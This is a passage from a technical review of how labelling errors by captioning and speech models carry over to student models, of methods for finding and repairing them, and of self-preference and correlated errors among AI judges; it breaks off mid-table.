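USR 2.0 uses the CTC output to guide the decoder. For about half of the training steps, the labeller's decoder receives the CTC transcript as its preceding text instead of its own words, and the student's decoder learns from both kinds of label. The other steps use the original method. With fast decoding, USR 2.0 lowered the word error rate from 25.3% to 15.4% on LibriSpeech audiobooks and from 34.7% to 25.0% on AVSpeech, a collection of YouTube videos.

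A builder who tested only on talks like those in the training data would have missed the problem and chosen the model that did much worse on AVSpeech. When both outputs learned only from the decoder's labels, the word error rate was 2.8% on those talks but 52.3% on AVSpeech. Training entirely with the CTC-guided method gave 3.2% and 24.2%, respectively.

Haliassos and colleagues say the feedback loop made the errors worse. On long clips, USR's decoder did deteriorate more than that of BRAVEn, an earlier model trained without the loop. But USR was more accurate than BRAVEn on LibriSpeech and AVSpeech, so the loop didn't make USR worse overall. They did not compare the number of omissions in the labels with the number in the student's output, so we don't know how much of the skipping the student copied.

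Whisper generated the reference transcripts for AVSpeech, so part of the evidence measures agreement with another recogniser. The improvement is similar on LibriSpeech, which has human references, so agreement with Whisper is unlikely to explain the result.

Filtering by confidence doesn't catch skipped words either. USR ignored any token that the labeller's decoder gave a probability below 0.8, but a skipped word has no token to score. A builder could instead compare the lengths of the CTC and decoder transcripts and check clips where the decoder's is much shorter.

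### Correcting transcripts after training

A wrong transcript can also cause harm when a trained model relies on it to answer a question. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bagpiper*, trained a model that first writes a detailed caption of a recording, including any spoken words, and then uses the caption to answer. They tested the effect of transcription errors on 333 questions about speech:

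1. Bagpiper wrote a caption for each recording.
2. A separate recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, transcribed the recording.
3. A language model corrected the caption using that transcript.
4. Bagpiper answered the question from the corrected caption.

Accuracy rose from 72.4% to 73.0%, about two more correct answers. Tian and colleagues conclude that transcription errors have a limited impact on these questions. This is fair, although Qwen3-ASR can make mistakes too, and many questions about speech don't depend on every word.

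The test measures only errors at the time of use, because Bagpiper had finished training before anyone corrected a caption. If wrong transcripts in its training data had caused it to misrecognise certain words or misinterpret questions, the later corrections would not have fixed this. To measure the effect of errors in the training data, researchers would need to correct the captions before training, train a second model on them and compare the two models.

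Bagpiper's training data gives a reason to run that experiment. A Qwen captioner wrote the captions for its initial training, 422 million before filtering. One of the filters used CLAP to compare each caption with its audio, but CLAP can read only 77 tokens, so a language model shortened the captions first. A single wrong word in a quotation would rarely remain after the shortening, let alone change the score.

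Tian and colleagues also had Gemini extract transcripts from captions of LibriSpeech recordings. The word error rate was 5.5% for the captioner's captions and 5.0% for those of its student, Bagpiper before fine-tuning. A manual check traced nearly all the errors to the captions rather than to Gemini. We would expect similar rates if the student had inherited the captioner's mistakes, but two models can make equally many errors on different words. Comparing their mistakes on each recording would show how many they share.

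## Finding and repairing systematic errors in a labelled dataset

The usual way to look for errors in a finished dataset is to have people check a random sample. If a fraction q of the captions contains a certain error, the chance of seeing it at least once among n captions is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The audits of LAION-BVD covered 134 captions each. A sample of that size has a 49% chance of catching an error that affects 0.5% of captions. A 95% chance requires 598 captions. In a dataset of 10 million captions, this error would affect 50,000 captions.

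A clean sample is also weak evidence that a dataset is free of systematic errors. If people check 134 captions and never see a certain error, that error could still affect up to 2.2% of the dataset (the upper 95% confidence limit), or 220,000 of 10 million captions.

An auditor can't recognise a pattern from a single example. They must check about 1,260 captions to have a 95% chance of seeing the 0.5% error at least three times, and must then notice what the images have in common. Hochlehnert and colleagues grouped the main mistakes in their audio captions by what the caption got wrong: ten concerned sound events, five speech, four music and one a speaker. To find out what triggers a mistake, they would have had to compare the recordings, and 20 mistakes are too few for that.

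Sampling from a group of images where the error is common is far more efficient, but it is hard to know which group to check. Suppose 1% of the images show a refrigerator but no microwave, and half of their captions mention a microwave anyway. The error then affects 0.5% of the dataset, but checking 20 images from this group would turn up about ten cases.

### How Symbal looks for patterns

Varma and colleagues built Symbal to find such groups automatically. It searches for a false statement that recurs in the captions and a visual feature that tends to accompany it. In their example of chest X-ray reports that wrongly diagnose an enlarged heart when there is a pacemaker, it would work like this:

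1. A program splits the reports into sentences and treats each one as a fact.
2. A text model turns the sentences into vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones. One group might contain all the sentences that report an enlarged heart.
3. A checking model decides whether each sentence is right, and Symbal averages its decisions over each group.
4. A language model reads the sentences in the worst-scoring group and names what they share, here an enlarged heart.
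5. Symbal takes every X-ray whose report contains a sentence from that group, and clusters these images by appearance.
6. It scores the image groups in the same way, and a model names what the images in the worst one share, here a pacemaker.

Grouping matters because the checking model also makes mistakes. Suppose a dataset has 20,000 sentences, 500 of which contain the recurring error, and the checker wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones. A list of all rejected sentences would include about 975 false alarms on assorted subjects, which could hide the pattern. Grouping spreads these false alarms thinly over many groups, so the enlarged-heart group stands out.

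Varma and colleagues tested the method without grouping on datasets of photographs. The share of datasets in which it identified the false statement on its first guess fell from 92.8% to 41.9%. For the visual feature, the share fell from 49.7% to 3.6%.

### Planted errors and real ones

Nobody has a full list of the systematic errors in a real dataset, so Varma and colleagues built SymbalBench, a benchmark of datasets with errors they planted themselves. It has 420 datasets, 360 made from COCO photographs and 60 from chest X-rays, with 1.7 million image-text pairs in total. In each dataset, they added a false sentence to some of the human-written texts, more often when the image showed a chosen feature. In one, for example, they added sentences about nonexistent handbags to captions of pictures with buses.

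Symbal succeeds on a dataset if its top five guesses include both the right statement and the right visual feature. It succeeded on 63.8% of the datasets. Three large language models were given a sample of each dataset as text and asked to find the pattern, and the best of them succeeded on 17.1%.

| Symbal's result | Photographs | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| False statement among five guesses | 94.2% | 75.0% |
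| Statement and feature among five guesses | 69.7% | 28.3% |
| Statement and feature correct on first guess | 49.2% | 6.7% |
| Statement and feature among five guesses, with human reference text | 51.9% | 48.3% |

On X-rays without reference reports, Symbal was ahead of the best language model by only four datasets out of 60. The language model found 21.7% of the planted errors. Adding radiologists' reports helped considerably, but adding human captions made the results for photographs worse, probably because COCO's captions leave out so much that a true statement can look unsupported.

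Planted errors are also likely to be easier to find than real ones. Each is a complete sentence in an otherwise human-written caption, and each dataset has only one recurring error. Varma and colleagues therefore ran Symbal on real captions as well. For each pattern it found, they measured how much more often the false statement occurred when the visual feature was present:

| Source of captions | False statement | Visual feature | Times more likely |
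|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | Television | Desk | 13.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | Handbag | Bus | 3.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | Television | Computer monitor | 22.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Written text | Sign | 4.6 |
| Aya Vision | Vase | Couch | 17.7 |
| ShareGPT4V dataset | White tablecloth | Table | 17.2 |
| ShareGPT4V dataset | Black phone | Laptop | 48.5 |
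| ShareGPT4V dataset | Printer | Computer monitor | 121 |

The two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 make almost the same mistake, so choosing a larger captioner from the same model family may not remove it. Some of the other patterns are unsurprising, since a captioner can misread a sign only if the image contains one. The ratios also don't show how common an error is, because 121 times a tiny rate can still mean few captions. A builder should count the affected captions before starting a repair.

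The same Qwen model that helped Symbal find these errors also labelled the errors used to calculate the ratios. As a check, one person looked at 215 photographs of buses, judged whether each caption mentioned a handbag that wasn't there, and agreed with Qwen on 96.3% of them. This is good evidence for that pattern but little evidence for the others.

Symbal identified some of the errors that Hirota and colleagues' student model might have learned from ShareGPT4V captions, but neither study tested whether the student describes nonexistent printers next to monitors.

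### Checkers that share the mistake

Symbal can only find errors that its checking model detects. Suppose a group has 1,000 sentences about microwaves, 300 of them false. If an unrelated checker rejects 80% of the false sentences and accepts all the true ones, the group scores 0.76 out of 1. If the checker shares the captioner's bias towards assuming that kitchens contain microwaves, it might reject only 10% of the false sentences. The group then scores 0.97 and may never reach the top of the list.

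For photographs, Symbal's checker is a model from the Qwen2.5 series. A model from another family would be a better checker for LAION-BVD's video captions, which Qwen3-VL wrote, because a Qwen checker may share Qwen3-VL's errors. Testing on SymbalBench can't reveal this weakness, because a program planted the errors there and the checker isn't particularly likely to share them. A better test is to take real errors that people found in an audit and count how many the checker rejects.

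The best checker also depends on the kind of image. For photographs, the model named the false statement more often when it was given the image directly (94.2%) than when it compared the sentence with a second model's caption (85.0%). For X-rays, comparing text worked better. MedGemma, Google's medical model, found 75.0% of the false statements when it compared the sentence with a new report written by a specialist model, but only 48.3% when it was given the X-ray itself.

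Automatic filters, of which CLIPScore remains a common choice, have a similar problem. *BlendFusion* (2026), a pipeline that produces training data for image generators, captions rendered images with Qwen3-VL and can drop image-caption pairs with a low CLIPScore. The filter should catch captions that have little to do with their images, but a single false detail is harder to detect.

*Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (2024) introduced a test of whether CLIP can detect object errors in captions. A segmentation model lists the objects in an image, and a GPT model makes false captions by inserting absent objects or deleting real ones. CLIP passes if it scores the correct caption above all the altered ones. When *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (2025) ran the test, plain CLIPScore succeeded on only 12.4% to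 22.6% of images, depending on the image source. A finer-grained score, which parses the caption first, succeeded on 46.6% to 62.2%. CLIP models trained for the task reached 84.0% to 89.2%, so they are a better starting point for filtering out invented objects. They may do less well on a captioner's real mistakes than on altered captions like those they trained on.

A filter can make a systematic error more common. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) found that CLIPScore favours typical examples when it selects synthetic images. If the same is true of captions, a caption that invents a microwave could be more likely to pass because it makes the kitchen sound more typical. Suppose 10% of the captions for a set of kitchen images invent a microwave, and a filter keeps 80% of those but only 60% of the accurate ones. The error then appears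 in 13% of the remaining captions. *LAION-5B* (2022), which describes a dataset of image-text pairs filtered with CLIP, warns that such filtering may worsen CLIP's existing biases.

Filtering with CLIP can still be worthwhile. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) found that filtering improved students trained on synthetic images. But CLIP scored the synthetic images at least as high as real ones, although students trained on the synthetic images did worse. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a pair is good training data.

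### Repairs measured on the captions

One way to repair a dataset is to improve the captioner and caption the images again. Zhang and colleagues did this at Tencent for Hunyuan-Recap100M, a set of 100 million captioned images. They started with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters:

1. GPT-4o described a set of images, using each image's web title to add names. People reviewed the descriptions and kept 43,408, on which Zhang and colleagues trained the captioner.
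2. The captioner wrote eight captions for each of another 300,000 images.
3. A large language model split each caption into details, and a large vision-language model judged whether each detail was real. The best and worst captions for an image formed a pair.
4. Zhang and colleagues selected 218,000 pairs so that the better and worse captions had similar average lengths. Otherwise the captioner might have learned simply to write less.
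5. They trained the captioner to prefer the better caption in each pair.
6. They repeated steps 2 to 5 with the improved captioner and 200,000 more images, which gave another 139,000 pairs.

The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a better caption y⁺ and a worse caption y⁻,

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ) ] )

Here π is the probability the captioner gives to a caption, and π₀ is the probability given by a frozen reference copy. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the better caption becomes more likely relative to the worse one, a comparison that ordinary next-word training doesn't make.

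The share of captions without hallucinations rose from 48.3% to 77.9%. The second round contributed 3.4 percentage points of that gain. At that rate, about 22 million of the 100 million captions still contain at least one hallucination.

GPT-4o both wrote the first training captions and judged the final ones, so an error it tends to make could have gone uncounted. The method also depends on differences among the eight captions. If a captioner invents a microwave 83% of the time, as in the earlier refrigerator example, all eight captions will include it for about 23% of the affected images. At 99%, all eight will include it for about 92% of those images, leaving few pairs that could be used to train the captioner to stop. Preference training is therefore likely to work worst on the most consistent errors.

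Another option is to write new captions directly from the images or video. *Evidence-Aligned Benchmarking and Learning for Medical Video Language Models* (Gao, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) does this for MedVidBench, a collection of questions and captions about surgical and clinical videos. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had written the original captions. For MedVidBench-v2, Gao and colleagues replaced 21,254 captions with text based on the video frames, and a separate pass checked each new caption. For captions of a marked region, the checker also received the box around it. Each test caption had two drafts, which they reconciled against the frames.

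They then used GPT-6.1 Sol to audit samples of the old and new captions for substantive errors, such as the wrong instrument or action. GPT-6.1 Sol is from a different model family than the model that rewrote the captions. A second reviewer tried to defend each rejected caption, and an error counted only if that reviewer also found the caption wrong.

| Captions | With a substantive error | 95% interval |
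|---|---|---|
| Original, by GPT-4.1 | 13.3% | 10.0% to 17.6% |
| Original, by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.7% | 8.7% to 15.7% |
| New, for training | 2.7% | 1.1% to 6.8% |
| New, for testing | 0.6% | 0.2% to 2.2% |

These are lower bounds, because the audit leaves out errors that either reviewer missed. GPT-6.1 Sol comes from the same company as GPT-4.1, but it found at least as many errors in GPT-4.1's captions as in Gemini's, so there is no sign of bias towards a related model.

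Gao and colleagues also found systematic errors that came from the way earlier datasets had copied or processed labels. Endoscapes, a surgical dataset, provides safety ratings for every frame, but experts had rated only 19% of the frames, and the other ratings were copied from neighbouring ones. Gao and colleagues kept only the expert-rated frames. In another task, the "next action" labels were off by one step, so they withdrew the affected questions. A builder who finds the rule behind such an error can often fix or remove every case at once.

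Their study doesn't show how much the new captions helped the student. The final model was much better than their baseline at locating objects, but both had trained on MedVidBench-v2, so the gain came from other changes. To isolate the effect of the captions, they would have had to train the same model twice, once on the old captions and once on the new ones.

### Repairs measured on the student

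Zhang and colleagues did compare students. They trained one on 20 million captions from the original Qwen2-VL and another on 20 million from the improved captioner. In some runs, they also gave both students the same light instruction tuning:

| Training captions | Student's captions without hallucinations | Average score on 14 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original captioner | 65.1% | 57.8 |
| Improved captioner | 73.9% | 58.3 |
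| Original captioner, then instruction tuning | 66.2% | 62.4 |
| Improved captioner, then instruction tuning | 71.9% | 62.8 |

The first column is good evidence that better captions help the student, since GPT-4o judged 1,000 images and the differences are too large to come from the choice of images. The improvement elsewhere is small. Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 1.0 point before instruction tuning, but their average includes the hallucination rate itself, and without it the gain is half a point.

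Fewer hallucinations may not be the only reason for these gains, because the improved captioner had also learned to use names from web titles. In a recognition test covering 20 categories, its student gained about ten points on landmarks and twelve on plants, but lost seven on celebrities and six on clothes.

*Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) targeted co-occurrence. It gave captioning models a list of object labels along with the image, and swapped objects in the training captions so that unusual combinations appeared more often. The trained captioners then invented fewer objects. This repair needs no new human captions, but the experiment used much older captioners, so its results may not carry over to current ones.

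Builders can also collect new descriptions from people. *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI did this for 712,000 images without using any vision-language model. Annotators spoke about each image for at least 60 seconds, or 90 seconds in the later stages. Speaking produced more detail in less time than typing, and the recordings were evidence that the annotators hadn't pasted in a model's caption. A speech recogniser transcribed the recordings and a language model tidied the text, giving captions of 196 words on average. The 1.3 million recordings total at least 21,700 hours.

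Deitke and colleagues also had GPT-4o caption the same images, and trained otherwise identical students on each set of captions. The caption score combines the precision and recall of the captions each student writes.

| Training captions | Caption score | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Human, raw transcripts and tidied text | 54.1 | 76.9 |
| Human, raw transcripts only | 45.2 | 76.4 |
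| Human, tidied text only | 53.0 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4o, same images | 52.9 | 77.5 |
| ShareGPT4V and a GPT-4o version, 158,000 other images | 36.3 | 74.9 |
| None | – | 74.9 |

The human captions were about as good for training as GPT-4o's. When people compared the two students' answers, they preferred the one trained on GPT-4o's captions in 55% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But the benchmarks are not very sensitive to caption quality. Leaving out the captions lowered the average score by only two points, so removing errors from a few per cent of them would probably have no visible effect.

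PixMo's main advantage for builders worried about inherited errors is that its descriptions contain no visual mistakes from a captioning model, though the speech recogniser can still transcribe a word incorrectly. PixMo also includes examples in which people confirmed that an object is absent, which should help with models' tendency to say that any object mentioned in a question is present.

*DenseAnnotate* (2025) extends the spoken method to 3D scenes and lets annotators describe and point at things in the same interface. It cites a study in which speaking was 40% faster than typing. The PixMo team did not release its platform, but DenseAnnotate's is open source, so other builders can use it to collect descriptions for their own images.

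### Aiming human labels at the affected group

Having people describe every image again takes too long for most large datasets. At one minute each, 10 million images would take about 167,000 hours. If the builder knows that the captioner invents microwaves in kitchens with a refrigerator, people can just answer whether each suspect image shows a microwave. At five seconds each, 100,000 images would take about 139 hours. They may not need to check them all, because if the student gives the most likely answer, correct labels only have to outnumber wrong ones within the group.

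An object detector can help select the images, but it will miss some refrigerators, so people should also check a sample of the kitchen images it didn't select. The labeller's confidence is a less reliable way to choose images, as the gaze study found. When someone finds a caption that mentions a microwave that isn't in the image, they can delete that statement and keep the rest of the caption. Deleting every mention of a microwave without checking would take less work, but it would also remove the true ones.

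Varma and colleagues suggest manually reviewing the cases Symbal identifies, but they did not repair a dataset or train a student on the result. A builder who repairs a dataset this way should hold out some images from the affected group and have people label them. The builder can then train one student on the original captions and another on the corrected ones, and count how often each mentions a microwave in held-out images that don't contain one.

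## Scoring a student with a judge related to its labeller

Builders often use a model to judge which of two students is better. If the judge is related to a student's labeller, it may pick the wrong student, either because it prefers the style that the student learned from the labeller or because it overlooks errors that it also makes. Rewriting both students' captions in a single style can reduce the effect of style, but it doesn't remove errors the judge and student share.

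Here is how shared errors can reverse a ranking, using invented numbers. Student A makes 100 errors per 1,000 captions and student B makes 80. A inherited 60 of its errors from a labeller related to the judge, and B has none of these. The judge catches 80% of the errors it doesn't share and 20% of those it does, so it counts

A: 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44

B: 0.8 × 80 = 64

and ranks the worse student first. The judge needn't be this unreliable for that to happen. A comes out ahead whenever the judge catches fewer than 53% of the shared errors.

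### Preference leakage in text models

A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. In preference leakage, the judge overrates a student because it was trained on text from the judge or a related model. Li and colleagues measured preference leakage in language models, without images or sound.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5 and LLaMA-3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate student on each set of answers. The three models then judged the students in pairs on two collections of test questions. Let W(i, j) be the share of comparisons that judge j awards to student i, where student i learned from judge i's answers. For a pair of judges i and j,

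m(i) = [W(i, i) + W(i, j)] ÷ 2

score = ½ × [ (W(i, i) − m(i)) ÷ m(i) + (W(j, j) − m(j)) ÷ m(j) ]

with m(j) defined in the same way. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins, each student gets 60% from one judge and 40% from the other. The average is 50%, and the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%.

| Pair of judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
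| LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini-1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

For two evenly matched students, a score of 23.6% means that each judge gives its own student about 62% of the wins.

All the high scores involve Gemini-1.5. This may be because only Gemini-1.5 favours its own student, or because GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 have such similar preferences that each favours the other's student as much as its own. The score compares judges only with each other, so it can't distinguish between these explanations, and a score near zero doesn't show that either judge is fair.

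Li and colleagues used the GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 pair to test how the effect depends on the tie between the judge and the model that wrote the training data:

| Tie between the judge and the writer of the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
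| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

The preference was almost as strong when an intermediate model came between the judge and the student, so a builder should check for the judge anywhere in the student's lineage, not just among its direct labellers. The older series may have scored low for another reason, since its judges were GPT-3.5 and Gemini-1.0, and a weaker judge that chooses more randomly would also score near zero.

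The smallest students produced the highest scores. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn features that recur constantly, such as format. The score also rose with the share of training data from the judge's model. They tested shares from 10% upwards and found no threshold below which the effect disappeared. Direct preference optimisation, which the Tencent team used on its captioner, reduced the score to 5.2%, probably because it gives the student less of the other model's writing to imitate.

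Style explains part of the effect. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for students of GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, with a newer Gemini model as one of the judges. For LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini, it fell only from 18.8% to 14.6%. Judges were about as accurate as guessing when asked whether they recognised their student's writing, so asking them is not a useful check. A small classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time.

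### Twelve models scoring one another's captions

Koyama and colleagues looked for similar preferences in image captioning. Twelve vision-language models each wrote a one-sentence caption for 4,500 photographs, giving 54,000 captions. All twelve then scored every caption twice, once with human captions for reference and once without, producing about 1.3 million scores.

Raw averages are hard to compare because some judges are generous and some captioners are better than others. Koyama and colleagues therefore standardised the table of averages in two steps. To standardise a set of numbers, subtract their mean and divide by their standard deviation. Take three invented models, P, Q and R:

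| Captions by | Judge P | Judge Q | Judge R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Q | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| R | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Standardising each column removes differences in how generous the judges are and how widely they spread their scores:

| Captions by | Judge P | Judge Q | Judge R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.22 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Q | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| R | −1.22 | −1.41 | −0.71 |

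Standardising each row of this second table removes differences in caption quality, as measured by the judges' average opinion:

| Captions by | Judge P | Judge Q | Judge R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.37 | −1.37 | 1.00 |
| Q | 0 | 1.22 | −1.22 |
| R | −0.37 | −1.00 | 1.37 |

The diagonal gives each model's self-preference. P gave its own captions the highest score in the original table, but its self-preference is low because the other judges also rated those captions highly. R gave its own captions only 0.50 but has the highest self-preference because the other two judges ranked them clearly last.

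In the real data, all twelve models had positive self-preference, with and without the human captions. If the signs were independent coin tosses, all twelve would be positive about once in 4,000 tries, so some self-preference is very likely real. Giving the judge human captions did not reliably reduce it. With captions, self-preference rose from 1.84 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 1.08 to 0.55 for GPT-4o.

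The evidence that models favour captions from related models is weaker. Four of the twelve models contain a Qwen language model, and when these four judged one another's captions, nine of the twelve scores were positive. Twelve fair coin tosses would give nine or more heads about 7% of the time. Of the 495 possible groups of four models, the Qwen group had the second-highest count of positive scores. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two successors that inherited parts of its training, with scores of 1.40 and 1.30. Shared training data is a plausible cause, but Koyama and colleagues inferred it from the models' documentation and did not test it by training captioners with and without the shared data.

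The final standardisation also discards the size of the preference. If the other eleven judges give a captioner almost the same score, even a tiny bonus from its own judge produces a high standardised score. With twelve judges, the maximum is √11, or about 3.3. InternVL2.5's score of 3.02 therefore shows that its own judge was a clear outlier, but not how much its captions gained.

A single unusual judge can distort a row as well. With human captions for reference, Qwen2.5-VL's self-preference was only 0.49, because LLaVA-1.5's score for Qwen's captions was an extreme −3.25. We can work out the effect from these two numbers. The twelve scores in a row sum to zero and their squares sum to twelve, so the other eleven must have a mean of 0.295 and a standard deviation of 0.208. Restandardising without LLaVA-1.5 gives

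(0.49 − 0.295) ÷ 0.208 ≈ 0.93

which matches what Koyama and colleagues found when they left LLaVA-1.5 out. A ranking of models by self-preference therefore depends heavily on which other judges are in the study.

Some of the examples from Koyama and colleagues look like shared errors rather than a shared style. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption that described pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there, then gave the caption a perfect score. DeepSeek-VL2 called a bow a blowgun and scored its own caption 0.94. Most of the other judges scored these captions below their usual average. But these are selected cases, and Koyama and colleagues did not count how often a judge overlooked its own mistakes.

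### Measuring the bias against people or other models

In text, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used a simpler comparison that keeps the size of the effect. They had four model families judge one another's answers, and for each family they calculated

lift = support from its own family's judge − average support from the other judges

where support is the average share of wins. No judge scored its own answers, because each family supplied one model to write and another to judge. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support and the other judges gave them 54.4%, a lift of 7.6 points. Yi's answers were weaker. Its own judge gave them 49.7%, about the same as it gave the other families' answers, so it appeared unbiased. But the other judges gave Yi's answers only 42.1%, so its lift was also 7.6 points. Gemma's was 8.4 and Llama's 3.4.

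Awuni and colleagues then added human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons to their statistical model, and the family effect hardly changed. This is evidence that the effect was not simply due to better answers, although the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items they labelled. Much of the effect seems to come from familiarity. On average, judges assigned about twice the probability per token to answers from their own family, and accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61%.

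Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, proposed the DBG score, the difference between a biased judge and a "gold" one:

DBG = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the gold judgments give them

Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers 52.3% of the wins against Llama-3.1-70B's. The gold judgments gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 points. Comparing Qwen's judgments only with the Llama model's, which gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, would make Qwen look slightly biased towards its own answers.

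However, the gold judgments were a vote of three other models. People checked 100 pairs and agreed with the vote on 74, but this sample is too small to rule out a bias of several points in the vote itself. Large DBG scores are more convincing. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1, so very small models are poor judges of their own work.

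The DBG score can also fall without a judge becoming fairer. After Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same data, the models scored 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions their developers trained separately. The shared data may have reduced bias, but it may also have made the two models' answers so similar that neither judge had much reason to prefer its own.

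*PRIMEAPE*, by Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), is a benchmark of 2,205 pairs of text answers in seven languages with human verdicts. Its self-preference measure uses both people and control judges, which are six models unrelated to the one that wrote the answer:

self-preference = (judge − people) − (control judges − people)

Each term is how often that party prefers the related model's answers. Nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a related model scored between +5.2 and +11.0 points, and the other three were negative. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured those of an older GPT-4 by 7.0. The older model's answers were all in English and GPT-4o-mini's were in the other six languages, so the difference may come from the languages rather than the models.

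If both brackets cover the same comparisons, the human figure cancels and the measure becomes

judge − control judges

It then has the same limitation as the lift and the DBG score, because a preference common to all the models disappears. To detect such a preference, a builder has to compare each judge with people separately.

Such shared preferences can be large. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between descriptions written by humans and descriptions written by the same five models. Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. The models' extra preference for their own text averaged only 1.9 points across products, films and research papers (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The study would probably have detected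 an effect of five points, but not one of two or three.

When one student learned from model-written captions and another from human-written ones, even a judge with no tie to the labeller might favour the first student for its style. The PixMo team avoided this problem in one of its comparisons by asking people which student's answers they preferred. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) argues that vision-language judges can also put too much weight on how informative an answer is. A student that writes long captions could therefore score higher even if the extra details are wrong.

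### Errors that unrelated models share

The evidence so far mostly concerns preferences, and the best evidence on errors comes from questions with known answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice text questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has disclosed a link between the two models.

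Kim and colleagues then marked each model's answers using another model's answers as the key. The resulting accuracy is too high or too low by

share of questions where both are wrong and agree − share where the student is right and the judge is wrong

Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the judge and student are both wrong on the same 20 and give the same answer to 12 of those. The student is also right on 5 that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks the 12 as correct and the 5 as wrong, so the student's accuracy comes out 7 points too high. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A student smaller than its labeller will therefore often be overrated when the judge is as strong as the labeller.

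Choosing a judge from another company helps less with errors than it seems to help with style. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2.2 points in this collection, and that more accurate models agreed more on their errors even when their developers and designs differed. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges from the same family agreed about as much as judges from different families. The best five judges agreed with one another more than with people, and on 8.9% of the verdicts all five gave the same answer, which differed from the human annotator's. Some of these disagreements may be the annotator's mistakes, since only one person labelled each pair before a review.

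A standard formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of a panel. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much independent information as

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges from seven families, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. On three collections of language questions, the panel's vote was at best 0.2 points more accurate than its best member and at worst 6.5 points less accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found something similar, with 84.3% accuracy for a vote of 15 models and 90.5% for the best one.

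Newer models have the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of paired text answers. They were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Across the six leading models tested, the average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among the three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between the leading models and smaller open ones.

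Mixing strong and weak judges adds independent information, but it doesn't always improve the verdict. On one collection, a vote among the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven. On a harder collection, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

All these correlations come from text. Vision-language judges might share fewer errors because they have different image encoders, or more because several use the same one.

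### Choosing a judge

The simplest precaution is to choose a judge with no known tie to either student's labeller, and to keep any model that filtered the training data out of the final evaluation. For example, *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses a Llama model to supervise training and a Yi model to evaluate the result. If several judges are available, a builder can also recompute the ranking with each one alone, as *CAREBench* (2026) did to look for self-preference. If the ranking changes when the judge is related to a labeller, it needs human checking, though even a stable ranking may reflect an error that all the judges share.

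Koyama and colleagues' remedy is Pomms, a weighted combination of judges with weights fitted to human ratings of captions. Their preferred version has five members:

| Judge | Self-preference | Agreement with people, Nebula | Agreement with people, Flickr8k-Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
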